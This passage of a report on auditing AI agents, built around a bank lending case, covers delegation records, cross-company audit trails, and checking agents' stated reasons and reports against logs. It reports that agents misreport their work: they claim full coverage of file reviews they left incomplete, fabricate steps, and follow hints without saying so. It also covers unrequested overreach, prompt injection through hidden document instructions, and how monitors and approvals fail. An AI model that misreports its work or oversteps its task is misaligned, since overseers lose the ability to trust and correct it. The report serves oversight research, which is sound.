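A hash doesn't necessarily protect the customer's privacy either. If the bank hashes a credit score on its own, anyone with the hash can hash every possible score until one matches. To prevent this, the bank can add a secret random value to each item before hashing it, store that value with the text, and delete both when the retention period ends.

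## Recording delegated calls and the authority behind them

The records of the configuration and the retrieved page show what could have influenced the agent's choice of 15,000 euros, but not on whose authority it changed the limit or which of its calls belonged to the clerk's request. In older systems, an account name is usually enough to establish both, because the account belongs either to a person or to a program with fixed steps and a known owner.

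### Why an account name no longer leads to a person

Suppose a bank's nightly program changes interest rates under its own service account. The bank can look up who maintains the program and find every call it can make in its code. The bank can't find all of an agent's possible calls this way, because the agent's model decides during the run which tools to call and whether to hand part of the task to another agent.

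If the lending agent serves twenty clerks through one service account, its log entries all carry the same name and don't identify the clerk involved. Running the agent under each clerk's own account puts a clerk's name on every entry, even for actions that clerk knew nothing about. Both arrangements are common. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports a survey in which 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts and 31% had agents that sometimes operated under a human user's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% in the same survey could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which commissioned the survey, sells access-management software and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

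NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents with borrowed credentials undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action they later deny. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A bank's log, for example, would then show that the lending agent acted on behalf of a clerk.

A separate identity still doesn't show which request the agent was working on. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries describe this risk in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

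### The execution graph and the authority graph

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, examine what an investigator can recover from such logs. They work at Splunk, a log-analysis company that belongs to Cisco. They define a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a person or service gives to an agent, and they describe an agent's work with two graphs:

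- The execution graph, *G<sub>exec</sub>* = (*E*, *R<sub>causal</sub>*), has a point for each logged event and an arrow wherever one event triggered another.
- The authority graph, *G<sub>auth</sub>* = (*D*, *R<sub>lineage</sub>*), has a point for each delegation and an arrow wherever an agent passed on authority that it held under an earlier one.

Another relation, *R<sub>auth</sub>*, assigns each event to the delegation it took place under. In the lending case, the authority graph has two points: the clerk's delegation to the lending agent and the lending agent's delegation to the scoring agent. The policy search and the change of limit fall under the clerk's delegation, and anything the scoring agent does to produce the score falls under the lending agent's.

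The two graphs can have different shapes. An agent may run five searches in parallel under one delegation, with none of them triggering another. Conversely, the lending agent's request triggers the scoring agent's work, but that work takes place under a different delegation. Ordinary logs contain at least part of the execution graph, but usually no information for determining *R<sub>auth</sub>*.

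### Six events and two possible stories

Mishra and Sharad illustrate the problem with one agent that holds two delegations at the same time. The log contains six events from a file store (Drive), a messaging service (Slack) and a store of shared documents (Confluence):

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| *e*<sub>1</sub> | Read a Drive file | A |
| *e*<sub>2</sub> | Read Slack messages | B |
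| *e*<sub>3</sub> | Read another Drive file | A |
| *e*<sub>4</sub> | Read a Confluence page | B |
| *e*<sub>5</sub> | Post a message in Slack | B |
| *e*<sub>6</sub> | Write a Drive file | A |

They offer two ways to divide these events between the delegations, one by trace and one by tool, with the Drive events under delegation 1 and the rest under delegation 2. As printed, the example doesn't work, because all the Drive events are in trace A and all the others are in trace B. Both methods give the same division. A different second division repairs it:

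| | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Division by trace | *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>3</sub>, *e*<sub>6</sub>: read two Drive files and write a third | *e*<sub>2</sub>, *e*<sub>4</sub>, *e*<sub>5</sub>: read Slack and Confluence and post in Slack |
| Another division | *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>3</sub>, *e*<sub>5</sub>: read two Drive files and post in Slack | *e*<sub>2</sub>, *e*<sub>4</sub>, *e*<sub>6</sub>: read Slack and Confluence and write a Drive file |

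All four are ordinary office tasks, and the log is the same whether the person behind delegation 1 asked for a new file or for a message to colleagues. The difference matters a great deal if the Drive files were confidential. The trace labels can't be used to tell which request it was, because one trace may contain actions under several delegations.

The general proof takes four steps:

1. Take a log with at least two events. It contains the events *E*, the arrows *R<sub>causal</sub>* and the attributes of each event, such as its tool, account and time. Assume that none of these attributes encodes the delegation.
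2. Choose a set *S* with some of the events but not all. Assign the events in *S* to delegation 1 and the rest to delegation 2.
3. Choose a different set *S*′ and do the same. This gives a different relation, *R*′<sub>auth</sub>.
4. The log is the output of a function that discards the assignment: *F*(*E*, *R<sub>causal</sub>*, attr, *D*, *R<sub>auth</sub>*) = (*E*, *R<sub>causal</sub>*, attr). Both assignments therefore produce the same log, and nobody can work back from it to the right one.

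There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 ways to assign *n* events to two delegations if each delegation covers at least one event, or 62 ways for the six events above.

Like Nian and colleagues' result on missing fields, the proof mostly restates its assumption. It shows that the log rules out none of the 62 assignments, but an investigator would find many of them implausible and could also ask the people who gave the instructions. If only one clerk had a request open at the time, there would be no ambiguity. The difficulty grows with the number of requests an agent handles at once.

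### Why a session number is not enough

Mishra and Sharad explain why numbering each session and attaching the number to every event does not work. The scoring agent may run on a different system, which starts its own session. If the lending agent fails and tries again an hour later, the clerk's single request has two session numbers. A plain number also can't show that the scoring agent's authority came from the lending agent, whose own authority came from the clerk.

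They derive four requirements for a log from which an investigator can recover everything done under a delegation:

- Each event carries the identifier of a lasting delegation.
- The log represents authority separately from triggering, so that a delegation can span several traces and a trace can contain several delegations.
- When an agent passes on authority or starts another agent, the log links the new delegation to the old one. An investigator can then retrieve a delegation together with all its descendants.
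- All tools use a common vocabulary for actions and resources. Otherwise the investigator needs a separate search for each tool.

A free-text "delegation" field would not meet these requirements. Someone has to control who may issue an identifier; otherwise, a faulty agent could attach its actions to another clerk's request. An empty field would also be as ambiguous as a blank approval field.

### What the gateway experiment measured

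Mishra and Sharad propose to record delegations at a gateway, a component between the agent and its tools that logs every call routed through it. The gateway checks who made the request, issues an identifier for the delegation, and attaches it to each later call, including calls by other agents down the chain. It translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, such as read, write, share and invoke. If it finds no delegation, it writes "unknown". It doesn't need to inspect prompts or the contents of files. If a label from the agent contradicts what the gateway observed, the gateway's observation takes precedence.

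The main test of the idea was a simulation with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and three to seven tools. Between 10% and 40% of users had two or more delegations open at once, and 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier. The simulation ran three kinds of task 3,000 times each. It was then used to test three methods of sorting the events without delegation identifiers. One grouped events by trace, or by session number where the trace was missing. Another grouped events that happened within 5, 30 or 120 seconds of each other. The third combined traces, sessions, times, users, agents and tools, much as security analysts do now.

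The table gives the median number of groupings that remained possible and the median share of a delegation's events that each method found.

| Simulated task | By trace | By time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads in several tools | 1 grouping, 6% found | 169 groupings, 100% found | 1,543 groupings, 100% found |
| An agent hands work to other agents | 1 grouping, 100% found | 10,856 groupings, 100% found | 107,718 groupings, 100% found |
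| Repeated attempts after failures | 1 grouping, 4% found | 130 groupings, 100% found | 1,107 groupings, 100% found |

The paper's text attributes the figure of 10,856 to grouping by trace, which contradicts its own table of results.

Grouping by trace left no ambiguity but was badly wrong for two of the tasks. In those tasks, a typical delegation was split across 35 or 55 unconnected pieces of the execution graph, and the method treated each piece as a separate job. The other methods usually found all of a delegation's events, but the measure doesn't penalise a method for including events from other people's requests, so a single group containing the whole log would score 100%. With such a group, an investigator at the bank would find the lending agent's calls for the clerk mixed in with its calls for everyone else.

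The gateway's results of one grouping and 100% were guaranteed "by construction", because the experiment used the gateway's own record as the correct answer. The simulation therefore shows how badly the alternatives can do under stress, but doesn't test how well a gateway would perform in a real company.

A small live deployment measured the overhead, running each kind of task 50 times with real tool calls and producing about 70,000 events. The delegation fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes. The added delay was 0.01 milliseconds at the median and no more than 0.29 milliseconds for 95% of calls. For a bank agent handling 1,000 applications a day with three tool calls each, the extra 247 bytes per call would add about 270 MB a year. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead at full production volume. Searches took about as long as before but were simpler to write, needing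 one to three operations instead of five to fourteen.

This holds only for calls that pass through the gateway. In the simulation, each call had an 80% chance of passing through it. If each call at the bank independently had the same chance, the gateway would record all three calls (the policy search, the scoring request and the change of limit) in only about half of runs (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An agent that found a password in a file and used it to reach the customer database directly would leave no entry at the gateway.

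Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the log with a list of expected tools and treating a tool with no entries as suspicious. A lack of entries is weak evidence, however, when an agent chooses its tools as it goes, because it may not have needed that one. The bank would do better to make the database reject any change that doesn't arrive through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad's design leaves this enforcement to whoever installs it.

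### The fields of a delegation record

The gateway's event records identify a delegation but not its terms, since the required fields don't include what the agent was allowed to do or for how long. The bank needs a separate record for each grant of authority. In the lending case, with invented identifiers and times, the two records might look like this:

| Field | Delegation D1 | Delegation D2 |
|---|---|---|
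| Grantor | The clerk | The lending agent |
| Recipient | The lending agent, configuration e862 | The scoring agent |
| Scope | Process one application: search policies, obtain a score, and set this customer's limit within the policy in force | Read this customer's credit file and return a score |
| Expiry | 17:00 on the day of the run | 10:50 on the same day |
| Parent delegation | None; the clerk's authority comes from the post | D1 |
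| Revocation | None | None |

The wording of the scope determines how useful the record is. With the scope above, an auditor can see that a limit of 15,000 exceeded what the clerk had delegated, because the policy in force capped it at 8,000. If the scope read only "set credit limits", the same action would appear authorised.

A grant can also carry conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several types, including delegations that hold only in a certain region, that an agent may pass on only a fixed number of times, or that need several people to agree. The bank could have used the last type for limits above 10,000 euros, requiring the clerk and a supervisor to grant the delegation jointly. If the gateway had enforced that condition, deleting a sentence from the agent's instructions would not have removed the check.

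The grantor and the agent's owner can be different people. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. The clerk delegated one application, but the lending agent's owner might be a manager who has never heard of the customer. The bank should keep the owner's name in its register of agents, where an investigator can look it up using the recipient field.

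Expiry limits the damage when nobody remembers to withdraw a grant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations not to let agents start unapproved delegations without explicit expiry timers and a recorded chain of grants. A bank may also need to withdraw authority early, and what should then happen to agents further down the chain is less clear. If the scoring agent also works for a mortgage agent, and the bank revokes the lending agent's right to use it, shutting down the scoring agent would disrupt mortgages unnecessarily.

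*VERA* (2026) proposes a rule for this case. If *G* is the graph of delegations and *e* is the delegation that the bank withdraws, the agents that lose their authority are reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}), meaning those that had a path from an original source of authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. The scoring agent continues to work because it still has a path through the mortgage agent. The rule assumes that any one path is enough, so it would not suit cases where a clerk and a supervisor must both approve. It also determines only whether the scoring agent still has authority from any source. To find out whether a particular score was authorised, an investigator still needs the delegation identifier on the call that produced it and the exact time of the withdrawal.

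### SARC's attribution tuple

A delegation record describes a grant, and an investigator also needs to connect each action to the grants behind it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for controlling agents while they run, proposes attaching six items to every action:

*α* = ⟨**P**, planner, executor, tool, auth, *C<sub>eval</sub>*⟩

**P** is the chain from the original person to the agent that acted. The planner is the agent that selected the action, and the executor is the one that issued the tool call. The last two items are the authority in force at that moment and the set of rules that the software evaluated, with their results. For two actions in the lending case, the tuple might contain:

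| Item | Change of limit | Reading the credit file |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | Clerk, lending agent | Clerk, lending agent, scoring agent |
| Planner | Lending agent | Scoring agent |
| Executor | Lending agent | Scoring agent |
| Tool | Customer database | Credit-file service |
| auth | Set this customer's limit within the policy in force | Read this customer's credit file |
| *C<sub>eval</sub>* | None | Customer's identity confirmed: passed |

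"None" in the column for the change of limit shows that no software compared 15,000 with the cap or checked for human approval before the change went through. To know that these checks were required, an auditor needs the list of rules in force, which Besanson requires the organisation to declare in advance.

Authority in SARC can shrink along the chain but never grow. At depth *k* it is the intersection of everyone's authority so far:

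auth<sub>*k*</sub> = authority(*p*<sub>0</sub>) ∩ authority(*p*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ authority(*p<sub>k</sub>*)

If the clerk could approve no more than 12,000 euros by hand, the agent could not set 15,000 for that clerk, even with an account that allowed 20,000. This limit holds only if the tools check the whole chain of delegation, and many check only the credentials of the agent that calls them. If the customer database did this, it would accept the change because the agent's account allows 20,000.

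Besanson also warns that a long chain can leave a record that is technically complete but unreadable, because it attributes every action to some agent without visibly connecting it to the person who started the chain. SARC therefore stores the record as a tree and forbids an agent from replacing another agent's entries with a summary. If the lending agent's log recorded only "score obtained", the bank would lose the evidence of which agent obtained the score and with what authority.

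A prototype checker found a non-empty chain on every action in 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task. The proposal still lacks a realistic test, because filling the field in one's own simulation is much easier than recovering a correct chain from agents built by different teams.

### Permission to act and cause of the result

An authority chain identifies who permitted an action, but it may omit the people whose decisions produced the outcome. Whoever deleted the instruction from configuration 2.2 and whoever left the replaced policy page in the index are missing from the chain because neither gave the agent authority over this customer's application. The chain does include the clerk, who only made a routine request, and the scoring agent, which returned a correct score. A bank that treated the chain as an explanation of the outcome would end up blaming the clerk by default.

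Mishra and Sharad separate the question of whose authority an agent used from the question of what led it to act. If an applicant's document contained hidden instructions and the lending agent followed them, their gateway would still correctly attribute the change of limit to the clerk's delegation, because the agent used that authority. In another example, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches the customer records, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel. All four steps fall under one delegation. Software could flag the agent's first access to pay data without a new grant, but the log would not show whether hidden instructions, a vague request or the model's own judgment had led to it.

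The execution graph comes closer to showing causes. Its arrows can show that the lending agent's request triggered the scoring agent's work and that the scoring agent returned a score of 710, but not whether the score affected the limit.

### The IETF draft: each participant keeps its own record

Inside the bank, one gateway could in principle record the whole chain of calls. If an outside company runs the scoring agent, the bank's gateway can record only the request going out and the number coming back. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to connect records across company boundaries. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

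Their design has no central observer. The user's software, each agent and each outside service record their own part, and every request carries a shared audit context to the next participant. The context contains an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the preceding event, the name of whoever is acting, and the name of whoever they are acting for. An auditor later collects the separate records and joins them by these references. The draft has four types of record:

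| Record | Contents | In the lending case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, responses, approvals and refusals | The clerk's request and the agent's closing message |
| Delegation | Who passed which authority to whom, with what limits | The lending agent's grant to the scoring agent |
| Action | What a tool or service did, recorded where it took effect | The change from 5,000 to 15,000, as the database received it |
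| Authorization transition | Any change in what an agent may do, and what triggered it | None; a supervisor's approval of a limit above 10,000 would have produced one |

An auditor could put the authorization transition records in order and work out what the agent was permitted to do at any moment of the run. This is useful for long tasks, in which permissions may change several times.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company's log may show only successful calls. With linked records, the user could compare the request at each handover, find where "cheap" was dropped, and know which company to ask for a refund.

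The draft is far from being a standard. It is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. Its first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, dates from May 2026. The current version dates from 7 September and will expire on 11 March 2027 unless it is renewed. Official guidance in the United States is not much further along. The page for NIST's project on agent identity, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments.

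Payment companies have moved faster on a narrower problem. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user authorises a transaction by signing a mandate. A hash ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction, and the protocol returns a receipt. This method suits purchases because the user can approve a particular item at a particular price. The clerk's request left the amount open, so a signed copy would prove that the clerk had asked for the application to be processed, but not that the clerk had approved 15,000 euros.

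### What is lost when several companies hold the chain

Suppose the score of 710 had been wrong. The bank could show what it asked and received, but the outside company would hold the scoring agent's configuration, the credit data the agent read and the records of any calls it made to further suppliers. Without a shared identifier, the two companies would have to match their logs by customer and time, which becomes unreliable if the bank requested several scores for the same person. The AI Act also won't require either company to keep the other's logs, so one may delete its part of the record before the other does, leaving the chain incomplete.

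A shared reference doesn't guarantee that anyone will write an honest record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what it did, or if all the operators collude. Besanson leaves open how to govern agents owned by outside parties in a market, where the organisation that started the task doesn't control the agents that bid for it.

Companies also have reasons to keep the chain private. The audit context can reveal to each supplier that a larger task exists, roughly how big it is, and who took part before them. A scoring company could use it to learn about the bank's customers and its other suppliers. The draft suggests replacing the earlier part of the chain with a meaningless identifier at the company's boundary, and letting only the company where the task began keep the key. This protects the bank's business, but an investigator who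 starts from the scoring company's records can't trace the task back to the clerk without the bank's help.

The bank can settle much of this in its contract with the scoring company. The contract could require the company to store the bank's identifier with each score, keep its records for as long as the bank keeps its own, and release them to an investigator. The bank has to set these terms before anything goes wrong, because after a disputed score the scoring company may have the most to lose from what its logs show.

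## Recording the agent's reasons and the human part in the decision

A delegation record shows what the clerk allowed the agent to do, but not why the agent chose 15,000 euros or whether anyone at the bank saw the figure before the database stored it. The bank also has to record the agent's stated reasons and the part people played in each action.

### What a record of judgment can hold

An agent's reasoning text and closing message may both contain reasons for its actions, but they are hard to search because two runs may give the same reason in different words or leave it out. A structured record has the same fields every time. For the lending case, with invented entries, it might look like this:

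| Item | Entry | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find the policy, get a score, set the limit | The plan had no step for checking that the policy was still in force |
| Options considered | 10,000 and 15,000 | The agent listed no figure within the current cap of 8,000 |
| Evidence cited | Lending policy, version 6; score of 710 | Version 7 had already replaced the cited page |
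| Reason stated | "The policy allows 15,000 for this score" | Whether the text of version 6 supports this |
| Revisions to the plan | None | Nothing the agent read led it to record a change of approach |

### The Agent Execution Record

Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud service, propose a record of this kind, which they call the Agent Execution Record. At each step, the agent fills in its intent (why it is taking the action), its observation (what it concludes from the result) and its inference (how that conclusion affects what it does next). In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent investigates failed connections to a payments database that runs on several machines:

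1. The agent writes a plan: check that the database's network name leads to the right addresses, then check the listeners (the programs that accept connections on each machine), the network and any recent changes.
2. It looks up the name, gets three addresses and rules out a naming fault.
3. It checks the listeners and finds none running on the third machine. Its inference is that this explains the failed connections but not why the listener stopped. It writes a second plan, which cites this step as the reason for the revision.
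4. Two further steps examine the third machine's status and logs. The agent concludes that the machine ran out of memory.

The final verdict cites the last three steps as evidence. It also lists two explanations the agent rejected, a naming fault and a network fault, and the step that ruled out each one.

A neat record can make a conclusion look better supported than it is, as one of those rejections shows. The verdict rules out a network fault on the grounds that all the machines were reachable, with the name lookup as evidence, but a lookup only returns addresses and doesn't contact the machines.

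Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably recover these fields later from saved states, even if the states include every word the model generated. For example, two runs might both check the listeners at the second step, one because the agent is working through the layers of the system in order, and the other because it has noticed a code in the error message that points to the listener. The tool calls and results would be identical, and the model may not have written down its reason in either run. When a model does write down its reason, the wording varies with the model and its settings, so a program that extracted reasons from a thousand runs would produce inconsistent data.

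This is a good argument for collecting reasons in a fixed form during the run, but its premise that a stated reason may be a rationalisation applies equally to reasons the agent records as it works. The bank could compare reasons across runs without knowing whether they were true. Asking for reasons can also change the agent's behaviour (Vispute and Kadam think it often improves the answers), so the request belongs in the configuration manifest.

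They accept that the fields contain only the agent's own report, and that an agent may produce a coherent story or plausible but empty entries. They argue that doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported and are still useful. The comparison is limited, because a hospital can question a doctor about a note and discipline one who falsifies it.

### How often stated reasons omit an influence

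To test a model's stated reasons, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning text acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

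*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by kind of hint, and was 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before and 79.4% when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

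These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier one. Young suggests the figures differ because the hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

The rate also depends on which text the researchers read. In a rougher keyword search, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) made a similar comparison across 10,506 cases. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of them, and in neither in 11.8%. A bank that kept only its agent's final messages could therefore lose much of the evidence.

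In the lending case, the misleading text came from a search, whereas most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, compared the two routes on 15 open-weight models. They asked about contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's own preferences. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They then measured how often an answer followed the preference although the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

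unrecorded adoption = *F*(1 − *R*)

Here *F* is the share of answers that followed the preference, and *R* is the share of those answers whose reasoning recorded the decision. If *F* were 0.5 and *R* were 0.6, the rate would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

The rate was higher for tool results on all 15 models, by 0.03 to 0.21. Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to attribute each piece of information to its source. With this instruction, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at recording preferences from the user's message.

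The test differs from the lending case in two ways. The researchers wrote the tool calls, so the models had not chosen to search. Also, citing a policy in a lending decision is normal, unlike tailoring an answer to someone's politics, so a bank's agent might leave out its source less often.

Researchers know less about the leading closed models, because several providers now return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones, but still follow some. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely mention the wrong hints they follow, at least in these summaries. A deployer's logs may not include even a summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found reasoning text in only 670 of 5,851 real coding sessions, with a median length of 40 characters.

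Hint tests may also overstate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on the hint. Its experiments used only small models of at most eight billion parameters. The bank can still use a stated reason as a lead, but the old page could have determined the limit even if the agent never mentioned that page in its reasons.

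### Comparing the agent's account with independent logs

Agents also misreport what they did, which is easier to prove because software can log their actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files and report how they had done it. The researchers counted a file as covered if the model received even one line that appeared in no other file.

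In 67.9% of the 1,140 file-review runs, the agent missed at least one file. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage and another 27.5% didn't disclose the gap. Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage, but it covered every file in only 47 of 100 runs, and 40 of its 53 reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. An agent has many chances to skip work in a long file review, so these rates wouldn't apply to a loan application with three tool calls.

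Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat an agent's plan, log and final report as three separate records. In the real sessions they studied, the report mentioned about one action in eleven. A short summary has to leave things out, so this isn't dishonest in itself. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. If the bank's agent behaved the same way, its reports would be least reliable for the unusual runs that investigators care about most.

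Where a fixed rule can check an agent's report against the log, the check shouldn't depend on a model's judgment. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim in a report, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human check found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation by Hasan and Biswas to tie an agent's status reports to logged commands, changes to files and checks of the resulting state.

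An agent's explanations can also mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews risky actions before Claude Code carries them out. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

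Vispute and Kadam check the Agent Execution Record against logs from three independent sources:

1. **Tool calls.** Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for tool requests. A wrapper around each tool server copies every request and response to a separate log.
2. **Shell commands.** A hook in the command shell logs each command and its arguments before it runs.
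3. **Files.** A background program logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. After the run, a program called a reconciler compares them with the agent's record. A logged call that is missing from the record indicates a hidden action, and a reported call that is missing from the logs indicates a fabricated one. The reconciler also compares the tool names and the values in each call. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn, so anyone who relied on its account would have drawn conclusions about the wrong region.

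The reconciler writes the result, a fidelity score between 0 and 1, without the agent's involvement. The score combines measures such as the share of logged calls that appear in the record and the share of reported calls that never happened. Vispute and Kadam don't give a formula for combining them.

Suppose the lending agent's record listed four steps: the policy search, a check for a newer version of the page, the scoring request and the change of limit. The record includes all three calls in the logs, so coverage is 3/3. The check for a newer version never took place, so the fabrication rate is 1/4. The bank should keep both numbers, because an average could hide an important invented step.

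This check would miss some actions. For example, the shell log records a Python script as a single command, whatever the script sends over the network. Vispute and Kadam describe a plan for testing the method but report no results.

The comparison can verify what the agent did, but not why. If the agent says it did a lookup to rule out a naming fault, the logs can confirm only that it did the lookup. The two runs that checked the listeners for different reasons would both get full marks, even if the agent had swapped the reasons. The false claim that all the machines were reachable would also pass, because the agent did the lookup it reported. To catch that error, someone has to compare the agent's conclusion with the result of the lookup.

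### Five levels of human involvement

Companies often describe an entire system as having a "human in the loop". This tells an auditor little, because one run can include actions that a person ordered and actions that nobody saw. The bank should record the level of human involvement separately for each action:

| Level | How the action came about | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by a person | A person asked for this particular action | The clerk types "set the limit to 7,000" |
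| Approved by a person | The agent proposed it, and a person agreed before it happened | The agent proposes 15,000 and a supervisor approves it |
| Chosen within a person's goal | A person set the goal, and the agent chose this action to reach it | The agent searches the lending policies |
| Triggered by another agent | Another agent's request led to it | The scoring agent reads the customer's credit file |
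| Run on a standing rule | A schedule or condition started the run, with no request from a person | An agent reviews dormant accounts on the first of each month |

The actions in the lending case fall under three of these levels:

| Action | Under version 2.2 | Under version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search | Chosen within the clerk's goal | Chosen within the clerk's goal |
| Request to the scoring agent | Chosen within the clerk's goal | Chosen within the clerk's goal |
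| Scoring agent's reading of the credit file | Triggered by another agent | Triggered by another agent |
| Change of limit to 15,000 | Approved by a person, if the agent followed the instruction and the person agreed | Chosen within the clerk's goal |

The missing instruction affected only the limit change, which was also the only action that altered the customer's account. Version 2.2 had its own weakness, an approval threshold higher than the policy's cap, which would have let the agent choose a limit of 9,000 without asking anyone.

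The surrounding code should set the level of human involvement from logged events, because the agent might wrongly report that a person had agreed. An approval also has to refer to the exact call, including its values. If a supervisor approves 12,000 and the agent then sets 15,000, the approval doesn't cover that call. Approval by another agent doesn't count as human approval.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approval of a single action from permission that lasts for a session or longer. After someone grants the broader permission, nobody reviews the later actions individually, so the bank should classify them as chosen by the agent, with a reference to the earlier permission. Such permissions are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either turned off permission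 prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The person most directly involved in an action may have had little power to prevent a mistake, so the level of involvement doesn't determine who is responsible.

### Why a recorded approval may mean little

If version 2.2 had still been in force, the bank's log might have recorded that a supervisor approved the 15,000 limit. That entry alone would not show whether the supervisor had examined the proposal or could have spotted the problem.

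According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. In a more direct test reported by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

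Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes don't obviously explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

A simple calculation shows how little an approval can add. Let *p* be the share of an agent's proposals that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer never refuses a correct proposal, the chance that an approved one is wrong is

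*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If 5% of proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, review reduces the chance of an error only from 5% to 4.3%. A reviewer who catches 89% reduces it to 0.6%. A loan supervisor's catch rate could be quite different from a coding tester's, so the bank would have to measure it.

People also approve actions that nobody requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. The approval rate was lowest (20.6%) for a public post saying that the user was travelling and highest (88.2%) for a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

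Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control.

Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a traveller may welcome a call to confirm a flight. But an approval is evidence only that someone accepted an action, not that the action was within the task or the rules. A supervisor at the bank might accept 15,000 as sensible for a good customer without knowing that the policy forbade it.

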